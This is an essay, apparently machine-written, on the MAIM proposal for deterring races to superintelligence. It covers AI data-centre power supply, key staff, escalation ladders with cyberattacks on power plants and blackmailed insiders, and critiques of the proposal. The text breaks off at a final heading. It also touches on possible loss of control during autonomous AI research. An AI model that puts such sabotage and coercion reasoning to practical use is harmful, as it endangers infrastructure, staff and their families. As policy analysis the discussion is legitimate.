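# Sabotage of energy supply and threats to key staff as ways to slow AI development before superintelligence

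## What AI development needs from the grid and from its staff

Sabotage, in the context of AI, means deliberately disrupting a rival's project by physical, digital or human means, often covertly or in a way the attacker can deny. Strategists discuss it mainly in connection with superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A government that expected another country to build superintelligence first might fear a lasting loss of military and economic power, and might try to slow that country's frontier development. Frontier development is the research, training and testing that produce the most capable AI models of the day. It needs very large amounts of electricity, much of it at single sites, and people with uncommon skills.

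### How developers build a frontier model

A frontier model is a neural network, a program made of many layers of simple processing units. The connections between units have different strengths, called weights, which store what the model has learned. Training means showing the network examples and adjusting the weights when it makes mistakes.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, divides AI development into stages. Developers first collect and clean the data, which can take a great deal of human labour. In pre-training, they train the network on billions or trillions of pieces of text, images or audio, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs). In post-training, they refine the resulting base model, for instance by rewarding correct answers in mathematics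 or code, and alternate this with tests until the model meets their specifications. Post-training takes a lot of skilled labour and a moderate amount of compute, meaning the chips, and the processing time on them, used to train, test and run AI models. Developers then combine the model with other software and release it. Using the finished model to answer users' requests, called inference, also takes compute.

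Pre-training, the step most people have in mind when they picture a giant computer running for months, drove most of the progress in AI for some years. Since January 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, gains in capability have come increasingly from post-training and from extra compute when models are used.

The final training run is also a small part of research compute spending. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026), a guide from the research institute Epoch AI, reports that training the last version of Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, took as much energy as a town of 4,000 Americans uses in a year. But companies use many times as much compute on experiments, dead ends and models they never release. At the three developers for which the guide gives figures, OpenAI and the Chinese firms MiniMax and Z.ai, final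 training runs accounted for less than a quarter of research compute spending. A rival that stopped one famous training run would therefore have stopped only a minority of the work. The pace of research depends more on steady access to chips than on any single run.

### From the power station to the chip

Electricity reaches a data centre much as it reaches a factory. Power stations feed a high-voltage grid, which wastes less energy over distance. Transformers lower the voltage in steps, and power supplies near the computers convert it to the low-voltage direct current that chips run on. The American think tank IFP explains that data centres need large transformers of their own because tens of thousands of servers draw power on an industrial scale.

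AI sites use more power in a small space than older data centres do. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* describes a standard rack from the chipmaker Nvidia, a cabinet a little over two metres tall that holds 72 GPUs and draws more than 100 kilowatts, enough for about 100 American homes. A rack in an ordinary data centre commonly draws about ten kilowatts. The power ends up as heat, so liquid coolant flows through metal plates on the chips and carries the heat to equipment outside the building. According to Ostrovsky, less than half of an AI data centre's electricity goes to the chips themselves. Cooling takes a significant share of the rest.

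Data centres get their main power supply from the grid, on-site generators, or both. Companies build their own generators largely because of the wait for a grid connection. The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that tracks energy supply and demand, reports in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* that slow grid connections in the United States have led developers there to build natural gas plants beside their data centres. It expects 15 to 27 gigawatts of on-site gas generation to power data centres by 2030, mostly in the United States. To keep its supply reliable, a site that relies on its own gas plant has to build 30 to 70 per cent more generating capacity than it would otherwise need, and the agency finds that most operators would still prefer a grid connection.

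Backup supply, usually from diesel generators, carries a site through a failure of the main source or a spike in demand. Training also creates a problem specific to AI, because all the chips work in unison and their demand for power rises and falls together. The IEA reports repeated swings of more than half of a site's rated capacity within a second. Batteries can absorb these swings, and the agency thinks data centres worldwide could have 20 to 25 gigawatts of them by 2030.

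Even with all this equipment, interruptions are routine. *AI's volatile power demand is damaging its own data centers* (Malik, 2026) draws on interviews with more than three dozen power specialists. It reports that Microsoft requires 99.999 per cent reliability from one planned campus, or about five minutes of downtime a year, but someone who helps to finance such facilities told Malik that some run closer to 80 per cent of the time. That figure comes from one unnamed source, though it is consistent with Epoch AI's estimate that AI data centres consume on average 60 to 80 per cent of the power they could, because of idle time and maintenance. Downtime is still expensive, and the estimates of lost revenue that Malik collected range from thousands to hundreds of thousands of dollars a minute. Developers who already plan for such failures would be somewhat prepared for sabotage.

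### How much power, and in how few hands

The industry measures data centres by power, in megawatts (millions of watts) or gigawatts (billions), because power limits how many chips a site can run. In November 2026 the largest AI site had about 1,037 megawatts of capacity for its computing equipment, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). For comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. The largest site now planned should reach about 2,263 megawatts in 2028.

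Epoch AI estimates these numbers from satellite images, permits and company documents, and expects about 80 per cent of its estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. The estimates are of the maximum power a site can draw, which is more than it draws on most days. The largest site may not host the largest training run, because operators can divide a site among many jobs and customers.

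Since mid-2024, the record for power capacity at one site has doubled every ten months (about 2.3-fold growth a year) and the record for computing capacity every seven (about 3.3-fold), according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Computing capacity has grown faster, as would be expected when newer chips do more calculations per watt. OpenAI is the only leading developer to have disclosed its total power capacity over several years. It grew from about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

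Electricity use by all data centres worldwide is growing more slowly than use by AI-focused sites, because the total includes data centres that do no AI work. The IEA puts the total at 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, equal to a constant draw of about 55 gigawatts, and projects 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, around 3 per cent of world electricity demand. Consumption at AI-focused sites rose by 50 per cent in 2025, and the agency expects it to triple by 2030. Euronews covered the possible doubling of total demand in November, in *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026).

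How concentrated AI computing is depends on the measure. Epoch AI tracks 96 AI data centres with a combined 15.1 gigawatts of computing capacity, or 19.6 gigawatts including cooling and other overheads. In September, when the database covered 86 sites, Epoch estimated that they held 44 per cent of the world's AI compute. The largest site has about 7 per cent of the tracked power. If compute is roughly proportional to power, that site has about 3 per cent of the world's total, so no single site matters very much to AI as a whole.

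A single large campus can, however, hold a good part of one developer's compute. Analysts compare different makes of chip by converting them into equivalents of the H100, a widely used Nvidia GPU. The site with the most compute in November 2026 had about 1.1 million H100 equivalents. At the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's central estimates, five leading developers were each using between 0.6 million and 1.7 million across all their sites. Their fleets have grown since then.

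Fewer companies own AI compute than use it. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of it at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from cloud companies, including some of those five. Epoch AI also finds that the leading developers probably do not use most of the world's AI compute, though their share may become much larger within a few years. For now, a developer that runs short might try to rent some of the capacity they do not use.

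Most of the tracked sites are in the United States, even though Epoch AI applies a lower size threshold to sites elsewhere. A Huawei data centre in China that Epoch AI studied in November 2026 had 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the largest American data centre. An exchange of attacks on big sites would therefore put more American compute at risk than Chinese.

### The people

Four kinds of staff matter here, and they do different work, often for different employers.

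Researchers decide which ideas to test, design the experiments and interpret the results. Since experiments take most of the research compute, researchers' judgement largely determines whether a company uses its chips well. Much of what they know comes from failed runs, and some of it has never been written down.

Training engineers keep large runs going. In a run with a hundred thousand chips, parts fail often, and these engineers find the fault, replace or bypass the machine, and restart the job. They also write the software that makes the chips work as one computer.

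Site operators look after the buildings' electrical equipment, cooling, network and physical security. Where a developer rents its compute, they usually work for the cloud company or a contractor. While a site is growing, this group also includes construction crews. One OpenAI site had about 3,000 workers in July 2025.

Executives raise money, sign contracts for chips and power, and decide whether to speed up or pause development and whether to release a model. A company can find someone else to sign contracts fairly quickly, but it may find it harder to replace the trust that investors and governments had in a particular person.

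The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds the workers who label and clean training data, a large group that accounts of AI research tend to leave out. The growing use of synthetic data is reducing the need for their labour in post-training.

### Outage, interruption and delay

Sabotage can put a site out of service, stop a training run, or delay a capability. Discussions of sabotage often conflate these interruptions, which can have very different lengths.

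Suppose a storm cuts power to a data centre for three days in the middle of a 90-day training run. The training software saves a copy of the weights every few hours, so when power returns, the engineers spend a day checking the machines and resume from the latest copy. The run loses a little over four days. The finished model may then appear four days late, or on time if the company shortens the testing that follows or moves the run to rented chips during the outage. If the storm also ruins equipment that takes half a year to replace, and no other site has room, the model may be months late.

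Only the last of these quantities, the extra time a project needs to reach a given capability because of an attack, is the delay that matters to a rival. News reports of an attack mostly cover the first, because a dark building is easy to observe. Delay can't be observed directly, because it is a comparison with what would have happened without the attack.

### Hostile acts short of war

Analysts use the term "grey zone" for hostile state action that goes beyond ordinary competition but stays below open armed conflict. Examples include a cyberattack that stops a factory and a campaign of anonymous threats against a company's engineers. An escalation ladder ranks hostile acts by severity, from spying on the lowest rungs to full-scale war at the top. The American nuclear strategist Herman Kahn made the image popular in the 1960s with a ladder of 44 rungs. The order of the rungs is partly a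 matter of opinion. For example, a government might well treat a threat to an engineer's family as graver than a wrecked transformer, even though the threat destroys no equipment.

The victim's response to an attack depends on attribution, which means identifying the attacker with enough confidence to respond. Data centre equipment also fails without sabotage, so investigators may have to rule out an accident before they can look for a culprit.

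A state can discourage attacks in two ways. Deterrence by denial means making an attack unlikely to succeed, for example by ensuring that the developer has spare capacity elsewhere and can resume work within days. Deterrence by punishment means threatening to retaliate, for example with sanctions or a matching attack on the other side's data centres. Unlike denial, punishment works only if the state can identify the attacker and the attacker believes the threat.

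Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is a proposed deterrence regime in which rivals meet any state's bid for AI dominance with preventive sabotage. Its supporters think a rival could slow frontier development by attacking its power supply or frightening its staff, without starting a war. They also think a rival would want to do this despite what it might lose in return, and they expect the threat alone to provide most of the deterrence.

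## The case that rivals will sabotage a race to superintelligence

In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang published *Superintelligence Strategy*, the paper that introduced MAIM. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation. Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was running Scale AI, a company that prepares training data for AI developers, at the time. The three want governments to deter other states from seeking dominance through AI, keep the most dangerous AI away from terrorists, and make their own economies more competitive, especially in chips. MAIM, the deterrence part, is aimed at any "aggressive bid for unilateral AI dominance" (quoted in Fortune, 2025), rather than at AI research in general.

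The paper is partly a reply to proposals for an American "Manhattan Project" for AI, in which the United States would extend its lead, build superintelligence first and dictate terms to everyone else. In a podcast interview that month, *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, 2025), Hendrycks said that the United States could no longer count on a substantial lead over China and such a project would be extremely escalatory.

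### Why a rival would act early

According to this argument, a government that sees another country approaching superintelligence has a reason to stop the project before it is complete, because it is in danger whether or not the other country can control the system. An uncontrolled system would endanger everyone, including the builder's allies, and the builder could use a controlled one against its rivals.

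This reasoning applies to governments whether or not they think anyone could control superintelligence. Pessimists would want the project stopped because they fear an accident, and optimists because they fear domination. It doesn't apply to a government that thinks superintelligence is impossible, far off, or much less powerful than AI companies expect.

States have often tolerated richer and better-armed rivals, and nuclear weapons help make that bearable. A weaker state is fairly safe as long as enough of its missiles would survive a surprise attack to devastate the attacker. In the interview, Hendrycks said AI might remove that protection, for example by locating submarines and mobile launchers or by designing a missile defence that works. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, put less weight on any one weapon than on the ability to invent and field new ones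 faster than everyone else. (Khoja is a researcher at the Center for AI Safety.) They doubt that promises of peaceful use would help, since an American promise, for example, would not reassure Russia much.

A rival might also have little time to act. "Superintelligence Strategy" uses the term "intelligence recursion" for AI research that AI systems carry out entirely by themselves, unlike today's AI-assisted research. Hendrycks gave the example of a developer going from about 200 human researchers to 100,000 AI ones, each working 100 times as fast as a person. Taken literally, that equals the labour of ten million researchers. But they would all have to share the developer's chips, and experiments already take most research compute, so progress would probably speed up by much less than those numbers suggest, though how much less is uncertain. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most frontier AI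 companies are planning for a recursion, and that states can't base their security on the hope that the companies are wrong.

Time's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, an article that accompanied the paper, argues that if China were about to reach superintelligence first, the United States might reasonably threaten cyberattacks on Chinese data centres. Americans should therefore expect Xi Jinping or Vladimir Putin to respond to an American project in much the same way.

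### The escalation ladder

The authors expect a worried state to start with mild measures and go further only if those fail. The first is espionage, which a state uses to learn how far a rival's project has got. States would do this anyway. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that intelligence agencies and cyber commands spy on rivals' technology, and prepare to disrupt it, even when the stakes are low.

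Covert sabotage is the next step up from espionage. Hackers or insiders, some of them blackmailed, interfere with a project so that its results disappoint and nobody is sure why. The precedent cited is Stuxnet, the malware that damaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme.

If covert methods achieve too little, a state may move to overt cyberattacks that stop work, including attacks on power plants to halt a data centre without bombing it. The next step is a physical strike on the data centre. The paper describes such strikes as probably unnecessary, and Hendrycks called them "pretty needless" in the interview, because disabling the power supply would have the same effect with less risk of escalation. The final step is wider hostilities, including threats to targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a country with a weak AI programme might even prefer a preventive war if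 it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes a similar regime, called "Threat of Sabotage", with a slightly different escalation ladder. It runs from cyberattacks and tampering with models to destroying data centres or the supply chains for AI chips.

Coercion of staff falls on the ladder's lower rungs. Hendrycks said in the interview that Chinese nationals make up a double-digit percentage of the top researchers at the leading American developers, and that the Chinese state could put pressure on them through relatives at home. He added that he was not calling them spies. He was describing pressure to extract information, but the paper also includes sabotage by blackmailed insiders. In both cases the attacker needs the person to stay in the job. The ladder doesn't include threats meant to frighten researchers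 into leaving, or violence against staff. The paper therefore supports a prediction that states will coerce insiders, but not that they will wage a campaign of terror against AI researchers.

### Why developers could not fully shield a project

A state that expected sabotage might try to hide its project. Hendrycks thinks a frontier project is too large to hide, because satellites would detect the data centre and people would notice if several hundred top researchers went missing.

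It might build underground instead. The paper estimates that construction would take three to five times as long as for an ordinary data centre, adding several years, and would cost hundreds of billions of dollars in total. Some of that money would otherwise have bought chips. A very large underground site is also hard to cool, and its chips are hard to replace when better ones come out.

If the record for power capacity at one site kept doubling every ten months, an underground site that opened three years later than its equivalent on the surface would face competitors with about twelve times its power. The sites now planned for 2028 imply slower growth, but the delay would still set the builder back considerably, and it would do the most harm to a state in a close race.

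Even then, rivals could target the site's employees and computer networks. Hendrycks argues that securing an AI company against a superpower would take many years and would damage the company, which would have to dismiss foreign staff or require security clearances. Rivals could also interfere during the long construction period, and Hendrycks and Khoja think powerful states could block the supply chains for the best AI hardware for months or years. A rival that could not reach the project could still threaten other targets.

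These are good reasons to doubt that anyone could build an invulnerable project soon. They are less relevant to partial protection, because a developer that has spare capacity at several sites, or can rent it, does not need every site to survive.

### A forecast and a recommendation

*Superintelligence Strategy* makes two claims, which Oscar Delaney calls descriptive and normative MAIM in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*. Delaney is a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank. The descriptive claim is that great powers will sabotage, or threaten to sabotage, a rival's race to superintelligence, whether or not anyone recommends it. The normative claim is that governments can and should make this situation stable and useful. Someone who expects sabotage to end in war accepts only the first claim, while someone who likes the idea but doubts that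 governments are paying enough attention to act on it accepts only the second.

Hendrycks and his co-authors have been inconsistent about whether MAIM is already in place. A heading in the paper calls it "the default regime", while the summary says more cautiously that the world is already approaching such a dynamic. The Time article predicts that MAIM will become the default as nations recognize the possibility. In the interview with Frazier and colleagues, Hendrycks said that he was describing where the world might be later, and that he didn't think China was aware of the idea yet. The claim is best read as a forecast of what governments will do once they take superintelligence seriously. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* says only that such a regime "may be a default".

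History gives the forecast some support. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* cites American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme, Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's, and American cyber sabotage of North Korea's. Governments evidently do attack programmes they fear. But the Allies were already at war with Germany, and none of these cases involved one superpower attacking another's leading programme, so they are weaker evidence of what China and the United States would do to each other.

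Hendrycks and his co-authors also hope to influence what happens. Hendrycks said the paper was timed so that when officials began to ask what to do about AI, there would be "at least something lying around". He had presented the idea to officials in Washington the week before. If enough governments adopt it, publishing the forecast will have helped make it more accurate.

Hendrycks and Khoja describe the default as "unstructured preemption", in which frightened states attack whenever they think they must. Their normative claim is that this should become a deterrence regime with understood limits. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that mutual deterrence has the advantage of slowing both sides, whereas in a race each side tries to slow the other while speeding up its own work. This matters most to people who think the world needs more time to make AI safe.

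### Proposals for keeping the threat stable

The first proposal is that states should make their escalation ladders clear to each other. A government whose largest data centre suddenly loses power might take this for the start of a war. If the two sides have already discussed what sabotage of an AI project would look like and what would provoke it, the victim is more likely to recognise that the attack is limited.

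States should also say which kinds of AI work would bring the most severe response. Hendrycks and Khoja's main example is an intelligence recursion, because it could lead suddenly either to dominance or to a loss of control. A developer could avoid the threat by keeping people in charge of its research, so the threat might steer a determined racer towards safer methods even if it didn't end the race. Hendrycks and Khoja don't think the definition of prohibited work has to be exact, since laws often rely on words such as "reasonable" and still influence behaviour. States can clarify what they mean in continuing talks, and if talks fail, a minor act of sabotage can serve as a warning.

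Their proposal most relevant to electricity is remote siting, which means building data centres and their power plants far from population centres. Hendrycks compares it to "city avoidance", the idea in nuclear strategy that the superpowers should aim their missiles at each other's military bases rather than at cities. A power plant that supplies a data centre may also supply a city, and an attack on it would cut off homes and hospitals. With remote siting, an attacker can stop AI work without doing much harm to the public. The victim then has less reason to retaliate violently, and the threat of sabotage becomes more credible.

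The authors have good reason to worry about power plants that supply both AI sites and the grid. Hendrycks told Frazier that China leaves the American grid alone because the United States would probably retaliate in kind. Hendrycks and Khoja note that American generals have indicated they would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear force. Yet the authors' preferred alternative to bombing a data centre is to disable a power plant. This depends on both sides treating an attack on an AI site's power supply as different from an attack on the grid, which is much easier if the two are physically separate.

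Some American developers are already achieving some of this separation by building gas plants beside their data centres. But most operators would prefer a grid connection, so many sites will probably keep sharing their supply with the public. Owners may also dislike remote siting, because it makes a site a more acceptable target.

Mutual visibility addresses a different danger, that a state will attack because it wrongly believes a rival is about to succeed. At first, states would rely on espionage. Later they could agree to verify where chips are and to allow inspections of data centres. AI systems could do some of the inspecting and report only whether a developer was complying, which would protect its trade secrets. As a precedent, Hendrycks cites the Open Skies Treaty, under which the United States, Russia and other countries allowed surveillance flights over their territory. He and Khoja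 think that governments will not rush to accept inspections without a strong reason, and that the threat of sabotage would give them one. States could then rely more on inspections, and less on spying and sabotage, for deterrence.

The authors advise states not to try too hard to protect their AI projects from each other. They favour security that would stop terrorists, thieves and rogue employees, but give much lower priority to security that would stop a superpower. *Against racing to AGI* explains that if a project became very resistant to hackers and saboteurs, rivals could threaten it only with missiles. For the same reason, the authors want states to develop better cyberattacks, so that they have options milder than a physical strike.

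The advice not to protect AI projects is hard to reconcile with the argument that full protection is infeasible, because the advice would be unnecessary if nobody could protect a project. The two positions are consistent only if protection is possible but slow. In that case, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) depends on states choosing to stay vulnerable even after they have had time to protect their projects.

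### The comparison with nuclear deterrence

The name MAIM deliberately echoes MAD, mutual assured destruction, but the two work differently. Under MAD, as Wildeford summarises it in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, China would very probably be able to retaliate with devastating effect if the United States attacked it with nuclear weapons, and the same is true in reverse. Each government knows this, so neither attacks. Each side threatens to punish an attack after it happens, and if deterrence succeeds, nobody carries out the threat.

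Under MAIM, the sequence starts when a state begins work that might lead to superintelligence, rather than when it attacks. A rival finds out, judges that the work is becoming a serious danger, and sabotages it before it succeeds. A government that foresees this may decide not to start, or may choose a slower and more open approach. It mainly stands to lose the project itself, so MAIM is mostly deterrence by denial. Punishment comes in only near the top of the escalation ladder, where a state threatens assets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore compare MAIM with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme.

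Hendrycks and Khoja argue that MAIM does not depend on attribution, because the attacker is removing a danger rather than retaliating. Sabotage can ruin a training run even if nobody knows who did it, and the risk of losing the run is itself a deterrent. They are right about that risk, but they also want states to use minor sabotage to show their growing alarm. Such a warning is of little use if the recipient doesn't know who sent it or thinks the equipment failed on its own.

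MAIM also depends more on intelligence agencies than nuclear deterrence does. A state that sabotages an AI project acts on a prediction of what the project will achieve, which may be wrong, while a state that retaliates against a nuclear attack responds to an unmistakable event that has already happened. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, stability therefore depends on each side having enough visibility into the other's projects and enough ability to sabotage them.

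A threat of sabotage is easier to believe than a threat of nuclear retaliation. A government that launched its nuclear weapons in retaliation might bring about the destruction of whatever it had left, so its enemies may doubt that it would do so. Sabotaging a data centre is far less risky for the attacker, at least if the response is mild. But it also does far less damage to the victim, and critics doubt that losing a project is enough to deter a state that badly wants superintelligence.

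Hendrycks and Khoja expect less of MAIM than of nuclear deterrence, which has lasted for decades. They hope MAIM can hold off the most dangerous AI projects for some years, until states can move to a form of deterrence they can verify better.

### What the authors have said since

The September 2025 essay by Hendrycks and Khoja is the fullest later defence of MAIM. When AI Frontiers, which Hendrycks edits, circulated the essay, Khoja commented that it perhaps made a better case for AI deterrence than the original paper. The essay is clearer about the mechanism. According to the Time article in March, a destabilising project should "provoke retaliation", but Hendrycks and Khoja write that MAIM doesn't depend on retaliation. They also set a lower standard for success, since MAIM could be useful even if some state raced for superintelligence anyway. The later essays on AI Frontiers' *Dan Hendrycks*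 page, the most recent from September 2026, are about other subjects.

Wang left Scale AI in June 2025 to lead Meta's work on superintelligence. Schmidt spoke at length about the AI race at a conference in March 2026 and did not mention MAIM (transcript in The Singju Post, 2026). He wanted the United States to win the race and said he was not suggesting "slowing anything down". Some of this is compatible with the 2025 paper, which also favours competition and reserves sabotage for bids for dominance. Schmidt said that AI could not yet improve itself without human help, so in his view nobody had crossed the paper's main threshold for sabotage. But he also said that AI progress was "not stoppable or controllable by any government", which is hard to reconcile with a strategy that relies on governments to stop it.

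## The case that threats of sabotage will fail or lead to war

Most critics of the regime that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed accept that a government might act if a rival were building superintelligence, but they doubt that threats of sabotage would stop the rival or keep the peace. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND, an American policy research organisation, wrote an early critique, *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage*. Wildeford and Delaney built on it in their essay. David Abecassis then wrote *Refining MAIM* (2025) for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works to prevent AI from causing human extinction.

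Abecassis tests MAIM against seven conditions for successful deterrence. A rival must be unable to reach the forbidden result without crossing a red line, the point at which the other side will act. The threatening state must be able to monitor that line and explain it clearly, and must have both the means and the will to carry out its threat. The threatened harm must outweigh what the rival hopes to gain, and the rival must actually weigh the two. Abecassis thinks MAIM's worst failures concern the red line.

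### What a rival can see

Outsiders such as Epoch AI can find data centres and estimate their size fairly well, and an intelligence agency should do better. A state would therefore struggle to assemble a record amount of computing power unnoticed, and its rivals would have some warning during construction.

It is hard to tell from a site's power use what its chips are doing. The same building can train a new model, run experiments that lead nowhere, or answer customers' questions. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), an essay by Jason Ross Arnold, describes two mistakes that could follow. American analysts might see China stockpiling advanced chips, conclude that it was surging ahead and set sabotage in motion, when China was only preparing a national cloud service. Or they might miss a new design for AI models and fail to act. Senior officials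 from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised in January 2025 when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model built with much less money and hardware than American developers used.

As algorithms improve, power use becomes a weaker guide to AI progress. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues cite an estimate in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that the computation needed to train a model of given ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, if training a model fills a one-gigawatt site today, training an equally capable one three years from now would need about 37 megawatts of the same chips. Watching large sites can therefore show who is advancing by sheer scale, but it is much less useful for spotting a developer who has found a more efficient method or is catching up quietly.

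A company's public models don't show how good its unreleased ones are. Axios reported in November 2026, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that both companies hold models far more powerful than their public ones. A government that judged American progress by the products on sale would underestimate it. But the Axios story was about the fears of people inside the companies, and a foreign intelligence service can presumably learn at least as much from insiders as a news outlet can. It is still easier to learn that a strong model exists than to learn what it can do. Abecassis points out that developers themselves can't reliably predict how capable their next model will be, and that they can improve a model considerably after its main training.

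Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM, and that MAIM at least gives states a reason to improve visibility. That is fair, but a state that has committed itself to sabotage is more likely to attack because of an intelligence error.

MIRI's essay also argues that the proposal is circular. States are supposed to use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, but without inspections they can't tell when to carry out the threat. Abecassis thinks states could avoid this problem only by threatening something other than the dangerous project, which would amount to blackmail. Hendrycks and Khoja expect deterrence to start with spying and add inspections later, which would solve the problem if spying alone could support a crude threat.

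China could perhaps track the progress of American companies. Delaney doubts that they can stop China from following their technical work, and AI Frontiers' essay calls security at even the biggest laboratories "shockingly lax". Arnold thinks Chinese laboratories are harder to infiltrate, although Chinese firms make more of their models public. Even if China watched an American project closely, it might not see the danger in time. Delaney notes that predicting the effects of a new technology is much harder than tracking it, and that influential people in China are more sceptical than Americans that today's kind of AI will lead to superintelligence.

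### Where to draw the line

No event in AI development is as obvious as a nuclear attack. Wildeford and Delaney worry about "salami slicing", in which a developer advances in steps too small for any one of them to seem worth a confrontation.

Hendrycks expects an intelligence recursion, the main candidate for a red line, to take months and to be visible enough for a rival to disrupt. Abecassis objects that a red line there is about as late as anyone could react, and leaves no margin if the recursion goes faster than expected. The recursion also has no sharp beginning, because AI's contribution to research grows smoothly. Crossing an earlier line, set at models capable of such research, would be hard to distinguish from ordinary commerce. A model that is better at programming will probably be better at AI research too, whether or not its developer intended that.

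According to Hendrycks and Khoja, most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months to years, which would give rivals time to act. If that time proved too short, inspections could support earlier red lines. They agree that a threshold as vague as "AGI" (artificial general intelligence, usually meaning AI that matches humans across most tasks) would be useless, but argue that deterrence does not need a precise one. They note that no rival has taken down the American power grid, although the United States has never said exactly which cyberattacks would bring which response. Delaney adds that NATO has no clear rule for when to shoot down Russian aircraft, but Russia would probably be bolder if it knew that NATO never would.

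These examples show that a state can be vague about its response, but they are weaker evidence that it can be vague about what counts as an offence. When a city loses power or a jet crosses a border, both sides can see that something has happened. If China accused an American company of starting a recursion, the company might sincerely deny it, and the two governments might never agree on whether any offence had taken place.

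Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, doubts there will be a decisive moment. He expects superintelligence to emerge from a thousand incremental steps, at different times in different fields, with years between many discoveries and their practical use. If he is right, states will have no clear threshold at which to attack, but they will also have less reason to attack. A sudden transition would be more dangerous and would provide a clearer threshold, but it might leave no time to respond. Delaney thinks MAIM would work best if the transition took months to years, which would be slow enough for a rival to notice and fast enough to give the leader a decisive advantage.

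Abecassis would move the line much further back, to the production of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres, because outsiders can monitor both. This would sacrifice some of the benefits of advanced AI and change the purpose of the threat from preventing a final dash for dominance to preventing advanced AI development altogether.

### Whether anyone would believe the threat

Mazarr says that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that frontier AI development depends on very expensive hardware in a few conspicuous places, and that most laboratories are poorly secured.

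Who is right depends on what the attacker wants to stop. Even the large sites that Epoch AI tracks held less than half of the world's AI compute in September 2026, so halting AI in general would take a huge campaign. Interrupting one developer's leading project would take much less. Abecassis argues, however, that sabotage would mostly cause delay, because developers can go back to an earlier copy of a model and start again. Even Stuxnet probably affected only about 11 per cent of the Iranian centrifuges it could have. In two series of tabletop exercises he describes, the American and Chinese sides commonly sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed both sides without stopping either. He calls this a limited sample, and the results depend heavily on what the designers of such games assume about sabotage.

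The attacker also needs the will to act. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. Governments also see training an AI model as normal and legitimate, but an attack on a data centre as outrageous.

Hendrycks and Khoja think these norms will change as governments understand the stakes, just as governments came to accept mutual assured destruction, which would have sounded absurd in 1930. Rehman and colleagues call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja say that description better fits a bid for total dominance, and that sabotage in response is self-defence. Delaney raises the more practical problem that China has issued many "final warnings" that came to little, so Americans might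 assume it was bluffing. A state could show it was serious by starting with mild measures, but only if the victim noticed them and understood what they meant.

How much a rival would risk to stop an AI project depends on how much it fears the result. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of essays from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, includes differing views on this. James Fearon argues that AGI would not let a state destroy a well-prepared nuclear arsenal in a first strike, or build a perfect defence against one. The attacker could never test its plan under real conditions, and the defender could use decoys, change its routines and keep its weapons off computer networks. If he is right, even a far superior state could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival, and that rival would have less reason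 to start a war over AI. Mueller warns in another essay that leaders act on what they believe, so fear of a disarming strike could lead to an attack even if such a strike were technically impossible.

RAND's critics also argue that a threatened state may as well continue its AI programme, because it would lose the programme by giving in and would lose the same thing if it refused and its rival attacked. The problem is worse when success would be very valuable. Suppose a project costs C, success would be worth V, and the chance of finishing it despite sabotage is p. A state that cares only about the average outcome will go ahead whenever pV is greater than C. If its leaders value superintelligence at a hundred times the cost of the project, they will go ahead if the chance of success is better than one in a hundred.

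Abecassis acknowledges that real governments often dislike risk, and a high chance of losing a vast investment might deter them. A state that gives in can also spend the money on something else, and may get its rival to slow down too. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a state that raced anyway would have to divert research money to protecting its project, and that its rivals could do the state further harm. But that further harm would include attacks on things other than the project, which is deterrence by punishment. Abecassis considers that much more likely to end in uncontrolled escalation.

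### Hurrying, hiding and striking first

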